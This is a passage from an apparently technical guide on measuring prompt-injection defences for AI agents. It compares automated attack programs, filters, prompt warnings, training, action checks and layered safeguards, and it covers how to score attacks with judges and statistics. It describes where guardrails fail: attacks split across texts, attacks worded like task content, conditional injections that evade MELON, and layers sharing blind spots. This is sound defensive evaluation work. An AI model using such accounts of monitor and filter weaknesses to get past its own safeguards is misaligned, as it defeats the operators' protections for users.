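| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

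PISmith's larger collections gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The likely reason, according to He and colleagues, is repetition. A program rewarded for each success tends to keep using a technique that works. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which a program can produce without changing the technique. The researchers measured how well each collection covered the techniques in unfamiliar attacks, and neither collection's coverage improved much after the early stages.

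The evidence is weaker than "three out of four" suggests. Three of the differences amount to one or two scenarios. The two Llama collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons barely test the effect of quantity. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the 40 test scenarios were known weak spots, where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The result shows that thousands of extra attacks may bring no measurable benefit, but it doesn't establish that more attacks make a defence worse.

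*AutoPI* gives more direct evidence of repetition. It catalogues 34 attack techniques and counts how many produced at least one success. The table shows results against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. All the programs reached these success rates with no more computing than the AutoPI sweep used, but the technique counts for Climbing the Hill and PIMiner come from longer runs.

| Program | Tries per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
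|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 529 | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the AutoPI sweep but found ten fewer techniques that worked. More than 99% of its successes included the same technique. A team that blocked that technique might see the success rate fall sharply and conclude that the system was safe, even though other techniques would still work.

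This comparison favours AutoPI because the same catalogue guides its attacks and measures their variety. AutoPI still led in techniques when the comparison used equal numbers of successes and labels assigned without knowledge of which program had written each attack. Testers should report both how often a system breaks and in how many ways, as the paper recommends.

### Are these attackers too strong?

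Anthropic calls the threat model for its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive", as the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many tries at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers typically don't know the deployment they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A high success rate in these tests could therefore greatly overstate the danger.

The argument about unknown deployments is weaker when attackers can get a copy of the product. The shop's support assistant is private, so a customer has to guess at its instructions, tools and filters. But an attacker can install a coding agent or browser extension that anyone can buy, and practise for weeks without alerting any victims. Secrecy also protects a private deployment less if it runs on a well-known model. CAISI's attacks worked in three settings that the red-teamers had not designed them for,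 and some of the competition's attacks needed only slight changes to work in many scenarios.

The argument about detection depends on failed attempts leaving a trace and someone looking at it. If the shop's filter raises an alert and an employee reviews it the same day, an attacker may get only a few tries. But if the model ignores an injection without flagging it and completes the user's task, nobody may know of the attempt.

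An attacker also doesn't have to keep trying the same victim. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. If an injection works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents each read it once, it will compromise 20 of them on average.

Nasr and colleagues defend testing with powerful attackers for another reason. They want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, so they give a defence no credit for withstanding attackers who lack either. On this view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure in any strong sense.

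Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different measurements. If a vendor claims that its filter stops prompt injection, the test should use the strongest attacker available. If the shop wants to estimate its losses from dishonest customers, it should simulate those customers, and Anthropic's objection applies in full. The shop would still be unwise to rely on computing costs to deter them. The AutoPI sweep made about 305,000 attempts in roughly 96 GPU-hours, including the time spent running the target. Access and detection are more likely than money to limit an attacker.

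### Setting and reporting the attacker's budget

An attacker's budget includes practice as well as the number of tries. Anthropic's coding test allowed 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all tries succeeded against Opus 5 with extended reasoning. At least one try succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The attacking program had an advantage because it had practised on those same scenarios, but only against earlier models. The 0.56% therefore doesn't estimate how often a program tuned on Opus 5 could succeed. If the earlier models included Opus 4.8, the practice may also explain some of that model's higher rate of 7.03%.

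In Anthropic's computer-use test, by contrast, the program practised directly on the test cases. Its browser test allowed only ten tries per scenario. The three success rates therefore reflect different attackers as well as different surfaces. These results also don't include a public contest against the finished model. When Anthropic published the card in July 2026, it was still setting up its bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders would attack the model directly.

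It helps to give practice and live attempts separate budgets, because different things limit them. Practice on a copy costs time and computing. Live attempts risk detection. For the shop, the budgets of two simulated attackers might look like this:

| | Ordinary dishonest customer | Well-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | None | 500 tries per scenario on a copy of the assistant |
| Live tries | 10 tickets | 200 tickets |
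| Knowledge | The published refund policy | The full design, including the filter |
| Feedback | The assistant's emails | Emails, tool calls and the filter's verdicts |
| Question answered | How exposed is the shop to its customers? | Can anyone get past these guardrails? |

The first column comes from the shop's inventory and the second is deliberately harsh. The shop should report the two results separately, because their average would not describe any attacker. For human testers, the report should also state the number of testers, their experience, how long they worked and what they knew about the guardrails. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence in the system.

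Comparisons between attacking programs also need a common budget, and giving each program the same number of tries doesn't provide one. In the AutoPI experiments, 32 tries by PIMiner used as much computing as 529 by the AutoPI sweep, because PIMiner writes far more text per try. Climbing the Hill needed an estimated 78 GPU-hours of training before its first try, which its count of 41 tries doesn't reflect. The paper therefore compares programs using equal amounts of computing.

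## Testing different kinds of guardrail and what they cost in usefulness

Suppose the shop's simulated customer gets an improper refund in 3% of scenarios with every guardrail on. That figure measures the shop's risk, but it doesn't show which guardrail stopped the other attacks or whether any guardrail mainly delays honest customers. To find out, the testers must run the same scenarios with each guardrail on and off, and choose a measurement that can detect that guardrail's effect.

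| Guardrail | What it sees | What it can miss | What shows its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Usually one email, file or tool result at a time | Attacks spread over several texts, or worded like ordinary task content | Share of injections caught and share of harmless texts flagged |
| Warnings and markers in the prompt | Nothing: they change how the model reads text | Text that arrives outside the marked places | Attack success on each surface, with and without them |
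| Training | Everything in the prompt | Attacks unlike those used in training | Attack success against the same model before the training |
| Check on outgoing actions | The requested action, and sometimes what led to it | An expected action with the wrong details, or a false statement in a reply | Harm in the final state of the environment |
| Restrictive design | The user's request and the origin of each piece of data | Wrong content inside a permitted action, or a bad instruction already stored as trusted | Harm in the final state, beside the share of tasks completed |

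All five can also stop legitimate work, so every test needs benign utility as well.

### Guardrails compared on the same attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tested five guardrails on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten of their 40 command-line jobs. The rates below for rewriting and markers are calculated from the published reductions.

| Guardrail | How it worked | Average attack success rate |
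|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | A chat-safety classifier read each tool output, and the harness replaced flagged text with a placeholder | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | The same, with a different classifier | 43.8% |
| Rewriting | The agent's own model restated each output as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Markers | Labels around each output, with a reminder not to follow instructions inside them | 25.7% |
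| Explicit warnings | The prompt told the model to follow only the user's bracketed request, and repeated this after every output | 14.3% |

Attacks succeeded more often with rewriting than without it on GPT-4o-mini (by 2.5 percentage points) and Qwen2.5-14B (by 4.9), which the average for rewriting does not show.

None of these rates applies to the full benchmark, where the average without guardrails was 19.6%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the jobs on which agents were most vulnerable, because a guardrail can be shown to work only where attacks would otherwise succeed. The same five models averaged about 25% across the full benchmark, so the choice of jobs and attacks more than doubled their rate.

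The warnings' 43.9-point reduction can't simply be subtracted from 19.6%, because the result would be negative. The warnings removed about three-quarters of successful attacks, and the same proportional reduction would lower 19.6% to 4.8%. But that estimate assumes the warnings work equally well on jobs where few attacks succeed, which the experiment did not test. The few attacks that do succeed there might be the ones that warnings can't stop.

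Coverage was also uneven. On four of the five models, the rewriting, markers and warnings ran on only seven of the ten jobs. Those seven were more vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 43% in the full benchmark, compared with 22% for the other three. The classifiers had an easier mix of jobs and still did worse than the warnings, so uneven coverage probably doesn't explain their worse results, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain.

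This comparison used fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that similar prompt-based defences failed more than 95% of the time against adaptive attackers.

Chang and colleagues compared a different set of guardrails on GPT-5.6-Luna, using the 40 AgentDojo cases and 40 rewritten versions described earlier. No attack succeeded in the original cases, even without a guardrail, so those cases could not show which guardrail worked better. In the rewritten cases, seven attacks succeeded without a guardrail, compared with three with a small classifier based on the DeBERTa language model, three with PromptArmor, eight with MELON and one with CaMeL. A difference of four cases in 40 could easily be chance, so the ranking is tentative. The guardrails differed far more in how they affected the user's tasks.

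### Filters on incoming text

Testers can score a filter without running an agent by giving it texts already labelled as injections or harmless. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from the Mozilla.ai blog, tested ten open detectors this way. The injections were in 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables, and the harmless texts were 11,248 prompts from another dataset. The table shows five of the detectors. The last column is calculated from the published precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of injections caught).

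| Detector | Injections caught in emails | Injections caught in tables | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

Sentinel looks like a good choice for agents that read emails but useless for agents that read spreadsheets. Deepset's perfect record means little because it also flagged more than half of the harmless texts.

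PIGuard flagged a quarter of the harmless texts, so the post is generous in recommending it as effective while still letting harmless prompts through. Its precision was higher on tables (88%) than on emails (79%) because the table test contained twice as many injections, not because it flagged a smaller share of harmless text. In a deployment where one text in 1,000 contains an injection, the same detector would raise about 270 alarms for every real one. The harmless texts were also not emails or tables, so the shop would need to measure false alarms on its own tickets.

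A detector can separate attacks from harmless text almost perfectly and still miss most attacks if its threshold is too high. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small security model that can also act as a guard by scoring texts from 0 to 1. In a test with 165 injected texts and 70 harmless ones, an injected text scored higher than a harmless one 99.8% of the time. But at a threshold of 0.5, fixed before the test, the guard caught only 21 of the injected texts, with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught 88, also with no false alarms, but it was chosen after seeing the results and would need to be checked on new texts.

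A guardrail's effect on usefulness also depends on what the harness does with flagged text. In the same test, each injected text also contained three facts the user had asked for, and the guard refused the whole request when it flagged a text. When a larger model served as both agent and guard, it blocked 145 of the 165 texts at the same threshold of 0.5, and the number of requests it completed fell from 154 to 17.

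This may help explain why two filters with the same attack success rate affected the user's work so differently in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected instructions and remove them before the agent reads the rest. In the rewritten cases, the agent completed 90% of the user's tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the DeBERTa classifier.

Chang and colleagues also describe attacks that filters are poorly suited to catch. A filter that examines each text separately may pass several that are harmful only in combination. A small classifier may be unable to read a language or encoding that the agent's model can. An injection on the same topic as the user's request may look like part of the material the agent is supposed to use. A test set of blunt, self-contained injections would not reveal these weaknesses.

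### Warnings and markers in the prompt

How much a warning helps depends on where the attacker's text appears. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's published defences on three models in its banking setting. They put the same attack text in either a tool's result or its description.

| Guardrail | Attack success, tool result | Attack success, tool description | Legitimate tasks completed |
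|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut the success rate of attacks through tool results by more than two-fifths but didn't reduce it for attacks through tool descriptions, probably because this guardrail, like the delimiters, acts only on what tools return. A tester who checked only tool results would have approved it. Attacks through descriptions succeeded slightly more often with these guardrails than without them, but that may be chance.

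Delimiters barely helped even with tool results, but Nguyen and colleagues tested markers that cut attack success by 32.5 points. Their test also added a reminder after every output, and it used a different harness and different models and tasks. A test report should therefore give the exact wording and placement of delimiters, because the term "delimiters" alone is too vague for a buyer to rely on.

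The tool filter stopped every attack on both surfaces by withholding tool specifications from the agent. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%, presumably because the agent often lacked a tool it needed. The shop's customers can't reach its tool descriptions, so much of that loss would be for protection the shop doesn't need.

Warnings can raise or lower usefulness. In the high-risk subset, explicit warnings raised the share of jobs completed by 42.4 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points on GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points on Gemma-3-12B. All of these runs contained an attack, so the changes combine two effects. A warning can keep an injection from derailing a job, but it can also make the model ignore a file that the job requires it to follow. Measuring the harm from the warning alone requires runs without an attack.

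### Training

To measure the effect of training, Nguyen and colleagues compared Meta's Llama models with Meta SecAlign, a version of the same models trained to resist injections. On 400 combinations of job and attack, the training cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's lower final rate can't be due to a safer base, because it was the more vulnerable of the two before this training.

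The larger SecAlign model did less well against other attacks. It failed on 17.5% of the rewritten cases used by Chang and colleagues, the same share as GPT-5.6-Luna without a guardrail. The underlying models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SecAlign's training, but it does show that reducing the success rate of one set of attacks doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

A company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't get the untrained version. It can still compare two vendors' models, or two releases of one model, in its own harness, but the difference in results reflects everything that changed between the models, including how well they do the job.

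### Checks on actions and restrictive designs

Nguyen and colleagues found that late-acting guardrails were no more dependable than others, although they should be the most dependable in theory because they can prevent harm after the model has followed the attacker. They tested two such guardrails, which compared each command with a policy derived from the user's request. One adapted Progent, a system that allows an agent only the privileges its task requires, and the other adapted the main principle of CaMeL.

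Neither the CaMeL-style control nor the Progent adaptation measurably reduced attack success on any of five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rates with and without the control were too close to tell apart. In the tenth, the Progent adaptation raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%, though the 6.5% may be too low because a spending limit had cut that model's runs short in the main benchmark. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of jobs completed fell from 54.0% to 31.5% with the CaMeL-style control and to 17.0% with the Progent adaptation.

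The attack success rates may hide part of the control's benefit. A model read the agent's reasoning and commands, and counted a run as compromised if the agent had adopted the attacker's goal. A run could therefore count as a successful attack even when the control had blocked the harmful command.

The results also apply to adaptations of these systems, not the originals. Progent is designed for structured tool calls, in which the tool and its inputs are separate fields, but in this harness the model could write any shell command. The full version of CaMeL replaces the agent's loop, which Nguyen and colleagues did not attempt.

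Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL in AgentDojo, which does have structured tools. Only one of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded, the lowest count of any configuration, but the agent completed just 27.5% of the user's tasks.

Restricting which actions an agent may take doesn't guarantee that the details of those actions are right. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan will permit a payment, and an attack may try to change the account number. An agent with a memory may also store a malicious rule from an untrusted document and treat it as trusted guidance in a later session. Test scenarios for this kind of guardrail should therefore include attacks that alter the details of an expected action and, if the agent has a memory, attacks that take effect in a later session.

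MELON reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for tool calls that match across the two runs. It can miss an injection that applies only when the user asks for something particular, because that injection may do nothing in the second run, leaving no match to detect. All 40 rewritten cases had such a condition, which may be why MELON did no better than having no guardrail. This weakness would not show up on a benchmark of unconditional attacks.

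### Layers that fail together

Most deployments combine guardrails, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much a combination can achieve. Its browser test covered 129 scenarios, with ten tries at each. Anthropic ran the models in its Claude Cowork product, first without safeguards and then in "auto mode". Auto mode combines probes, which flag suspicious tool results, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. These are the results with extended thinking:

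| Model | Tries that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Tries that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

The evidence that auto mode works comes mainly from Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, because attacks on them often succeeded without it. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards in only 11 scenarios.

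Claude Cowork always runs with at least the probes, so no customer uses the configuration without safeguards. A customer who turns on auto mode presumably gains less than the table suggests. "With safeguards" can also mean different things at different times. An older Anthropic post about its Chrome extension charts each model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones.

The system card says that the two layers "fail independently", because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. Working at different points doesn't make failures independent, however. For any two layers,

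P(attack passes both) = P(passes the filter) × P(passes the action check, if it passed the filter).

Suppose a filter and an action check each miss 5% of 1,000 attacks when tested separately. The filter lets 50 through. If the failures are independent, the action check misses 5% of those 50, so on average 2.5 attacks succeed, or 0.25% of the total. If the action check misses exactly the same 50, all of them succeed, and the second layer adds nothing to the filter's 5% miss rate. Separate tests give the same results in both cases, so only testing the layers together can distinguish them.

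Two layers of guardrail can both miss an attack because the same feature gets it past each of them. In the refund attack described by Liu and colleagues, the incoming text resembled an ordinary payment notice and the outgoing action was an ordinary refund. An adaptive attacker makes these shared failures more likely by discarding every attack that either layer stops and working on the ones that pass both.

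Anthropic's table doesn't show whether its layers fail independently. The percentages for Opus 4.8 correspond to about 406 successes in 1,290 tries without safeguards and one success with them, so auto mode let through roughly 0.25% of the attacks that would have worked. Two independent layers that each miss 5% would produce that figure, but so would one layer that misses 0.25% paired with another that does nothing.

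Results for each layer alone would show how much each contributes. Anthropic tested probes alone on agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. The probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11% of tries, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight of 14. That test used a different attacker and surface, so the probes may well do better in a browser. If they don't, the action classifier provides most of the protection, and a fault in it would matter much more than readers might expect from the phrase "two layers".

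Neither table shows how many legitimate tasks the agents completed with safeguards on, so a zero in the attack column doesn't show whether auto mode is convenient to use.

### What the false alarms cost

Mayoral-Vilches measured both protection and usefulness on 32 AgentDojo tasks, running each task once without an attack and twice with one. The guards inspected tool outputs and any action that would change something. A fast version gave an immediate verdict, while a slower one had the same model generate its answer.

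| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Tasks completed without an attack, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| Fast | 4 | 13 |
| Slower | 2 | 22 |

The fast guard stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also prevented the agent from completing ten of the 23 tasks it could complete without the guard. The slower guard stopped slightly more attacks and prevented one task. A third guard, which looked for fixed text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the test used only two kinds of attack. When the agent was under attack, this guard also reduced the number of completed tasks from 42 to 18 of 64.

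Whether a guard is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks, 100 of which contain an attack. At the rates above, the fast guard would prevent about 19 successful attacks and spoil about 31,000 legitimate tasks, or roughly 1,700 for each attack prevented. The slower guard would prevent about 22 and spoil about 3,100, or roughly 140 for each attack prevented. The estimate for the slower guard is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of one task in 32, but even a small loss of usefulness adds up when nearly every task is harmless. The harm prevented matters too, since a bank might accept 140 failed tasks to stop one large theft, but the shop would not accept that many to stop a $20 refund.

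False alarms accumulate within a task as well. An agent may read dozens of tool results before it finishes, and each gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, and its errors are independent, the share of 50-result tasks with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395, or about 39%.

A filter that is "99% accurate on harmless text" would interrupt roughly two in five of these tasks. To interrupt only 1%, it could misclassify only one harmless result in 5,000.

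Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A filter may flag every page of one supplier's website and nothing else, which would concentrate the false alarms in a few tasks. Depending on how the errors cluster, a 1% error rate per result could interrupt anywhere from 1% to 50% of tasks. The shop should therefore run whole tasks and count the interrupted ones, instead of extrapolating from single texts.

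How much an interruption reduces usefulness depends on what the harness does. If it removes one irrelevant paragraph, the employee may never notice. If it stops the task, someone has to finish the work by hand. If it requires confirmation, employees who see frequent false alarms may start approving everything, which would weaken the guardrail against real attacks.

### A comparison plan

The shop can compare three guardrails: the filter on ticket text, the standing instruction to ignore commands in tickets, and employee approval for refunds above $100. It can run the assistant with none of them, with each one alone and with all three, testing each configuration with and without an attack. The scenarios, model, harness and number of tries should stay the same throughout.

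Using the same fixed attacks on every configuration makes the results directly comparable. But if the testers developed those attacks against an unprotected assistant, the results will overstate how well the guardrails work. Testers should therefore also give an adaptive attacker the same fresh budget against each configuration and report those results in a separate table.

An invented set of results for improper refunds shows what the plan can reveal:

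| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 40% | 90% |
| Filter alone | 20% | 80% |
| Standing instruction alone | 15% | 90% |
| Employee approval alone | 30% | 88% |
| All three | 14% | 77% |

Used alone, the filter lets through half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the standing instruction lets through three-eighths, and employee approval lets through three-quarters. If their failures were independent, the combination would let through 0.5 × 0.375 × 0.75, or about 14%, of those attacks, reducing the attack success rate from 40% to 5.6%. The measured success rate is 14%, so the guardrails mostly stop the same attacks. The combination is hardly better than the standing instruction alone, and it reduces task completion by 13 percentage points.

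These results would not yet justify removing the filter, because it might be stopping a few attacks that nothing else catches. Testing one more configuration, with every guardrail except the filter, would show whether it is. The shop can also have the filter log its verdicts without acting on them while the other guardrails run normally. It can then check whether the filter flagged any attacks that got past the rest, and how many honest customers' tickets it would have held up.

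## Scoring attacks and calculating the rates

The shop's comparison plan will produce thousands of logs. Someone then has to decide which attacks succeeded, count them, and estimate how much of the totals could be due to chance. Mistakes in these steps can be as large as the differences between guardrails.

### Final-state checks and model judges

A program that checks the final state gives the same answer every time, but it detects only what its author thought to check for. A model judge reads the log instead, so it can recognise a misleading reply or a half-finished theft, but it makes mistakes.

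Nguyen and colleagues scored the same runs of their command-line benchmark, INFUSE, with both the judge and the program, and the two methods disagreed on 10.8% of them. The judge alone flagged a compromise in 3,367 runs, and the program alone in 1,022. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the disagreements. When only the judge flagged a compromise, the agent had usually adopted the attacker's goal or begun work on it without producing the evidence the program checked for. When only the program flagged one, the agent had usually done something for the user, such as writing a file, that happened to match the pattern for an attack.

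The choice of scoring method matters most for partial successes. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, attacked an open-source agent framework in 14,560 runs with simulated tools. A rule-based program scored 5.6% of runs as full successes, and a model judge scored 5.3%. For partial compliance, the figures were 2.0% and 7.3%.

Testers can score some attacks with a program and others with a model judge. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, uses a program where success leaves a reliable sign, such as a scam link in the output, and a judge with a strict yes-or-no rule elsewhere. It also runs the same model on clean documents and subtracts the rate at which the "attack" appears to succeed there from the measured success rate. The shop could likewise use programs to check for refunds and leaked details, and a judge for replies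 that misstate the policy.

The scorer should be independent of the guardrail. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a separate check that looks for the harm itself and ignores the guardrail's alerts. If the guardrail raises an alert after the harmful action, the attack still counts as a success.

The results should also record why an attack failed. In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low rate of 3.2% because a cost limit cut runs off, not because the model was robust. By the program's count, its rate was 11.4%, only the seventh lowest of 19. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gives a similar warning about a small model, whose near-zero rate in one condition coincided with output in the wrong format. Runs like these need a separate label, because "attack failed" suggests that the agent resisted.

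### How well a judge agrees with people

To check their judge, Nguyen and colleagues had three people label 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The published figures imply these counts for 215 of the runs:

| | People: compromised | People: not compromised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: compromised | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Judge: not compromised | 24 | 140 | 164 |
| Total | 60 | 155 | 215 |

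The judge and the people agreed on 176 runs, or 82%. That sounds good, but most runs were not compromised, so two raters who handed out labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 62%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.819 − 0.616) ÷ (1 − 0.616) = 0.53.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A committee of three models from different companies, deciding by majority vote, reached a kappa of 0.92 with the human consensus, compared with 0.85 among the people themselves.

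The single judge missed 24 of the 60 compromises that people found and reported 15 that they did not. These errors partly cancelled out, so its total of 51 is fairly close to 60. A tester who compared only the totals would have thought the judge was decent, but the errors might not cancel out for another model or guardrail.

The sample exaggerates how often the judge errs on ordinary runs, because Nguyen and colleagues picked 100 of the 219 runs from cases where the three models had disagreed. But when the judge scored 388 other runs a second time, it repeated its first verdict only 90.2% of the time.

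### When judge errors outnumber real successes

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors change the measured rate. Let *a* be the true rate that the test is meant to estimate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it catches, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

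expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The expected measured rate is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.0145, or about 1.4%.

In 10,000 runs, 50 attacks succeed, and the judge correctly labels 45 of them as successes. It also mislabels about 100 of the 9,950 failures as successes. The reported rate is therefore about 145 in 10,000, nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of the reported successes are judge errors.

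These errors can also hide an improvement. If a new guardrail halves the true rate to 0.25%, the measured rate falls only from about 1.4% to 1.2%, a reduction of 15%.

A judge can make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge undercounts successes on one system and overcounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

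#### Correcting the rate

Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978. The judge's error rates have to come from runs that people have also labelled, and when few attacks succeed, that set may need to be very large. Suppose the judge flags as successful five of 500 attacks that people labelled as failures. The estimated FPR is 1%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%. With a measured attack success rate of 1.4%, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 1.1%.

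Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the labelled set and the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. This happens because the formula's denominator approaches zero as the TPR approaches the FPR.

When an attack rarely succeeds, it may be easier to have people read every run that the judge flags, which is about 145 logs in the example. Removing the false alarms leaves 45 successes, or 0.45%, slightly below the true rate because the judge missed five.

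Repeated tries give the judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would mark 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 tries each, even if no attack succeeded, assuming its errors are independent. They also asked Llama 2, an old chat model, for 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. A check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful at least once. A model judge counted half, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%.

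### From one try to many

Suppose one try succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Applying this formula to Anthropic's July 2026 results for coding agents shows how unevenly attacks succeed. The attacking program had 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios. The last column below is calculated as if every try against a model had the same independent chance of success.

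| Model, with extended thinking | Safeguard | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken if risk were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 0.56% | 13 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 7.03% | 23 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Probes | 2.09% | 15 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0.31% | 7 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probes | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |
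| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 0.45% | 8 | 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Probes | 0.41% | 11 | 22 |

If every try against Opus 5 without safeguards had the same 0.56% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries would be 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or 67%, and the attacker would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios. It broke 13. A 0.56% success rate over 8,000 tries is about 45 successes, so the broken scenarios averaged three or four each.

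The risk is concentrated in some scenarios. They may be easier to attack, or the program may have found an attack that worked and reused it in the same scenario. We can't tell which from the table, but either way the overall rate of 0.56% describes few individual scenarios well. The engineers would learn more from finding out what the 13 have in common.

In the Mythos 5 rows, the attacker unexpectedly broke three more scenarios with the probes on. That may well be chance, since the numbers of successful tries were close, at about 36 and 33. Anthropic gives the same explanation for a smaller anomaly in its computer-use test, where one extra success in 2,800 tries made Opus 5 look slightly worse with probes.

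#### Why the formula fails on an average

The formula works for a single scenario with a fixed chance of success, but not for an average over scenarios with different chances. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario and never in another. Within 25 tries, the chance of at least one success is 93% in the first scenario and zero in the second, an average of 46%. Putting the average single-try rate of 5% into the formula instead gives 72%.

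The rise from 57% to 80% that CAISI found over 25 tries follows the same pattern. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The average success rate after 25 tries would have reached at least 93% if every case had at least a 10% chance per try. Some cases must therefore have stayed very hard to break, unless the repeated tries were far from independent.

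Testers can avoid the problem by estimating the many-try rate separately for each scenario and then averaging. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, does this by asking how often k tries, drawn at random from those recorded, would include a success. Suppose the shop records 50 tries at one scenario and two succeed. The chance that a random ten of the 50 include at least one of the two is

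1 − (40 × 39) ÷ (50 × 49) = 0.36, or 36%.

This uses all 50 tries to estimate the risk from a customer with ten tickets. It assumes the tries are independent samples of the same attack. An attacker who learns from each failure makes the tenth try different from the first, so *Cortex* counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial with its own budget. To estimate the success rate of an adaptive customer with ten tickets, the shop has to run many ten-ticket attacks, each from the beginning.

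Resending the same text may help an attacker less than the formula predicts, because a text that fails once is often a poor attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* estimates that ten tries against a small model would succeed at least once over 99% of the time if the tries were independent, but 93.6% of the time (interval 82.2% to 98.9%) if the attacker resent one prompt.

### One rate for each attacker goal

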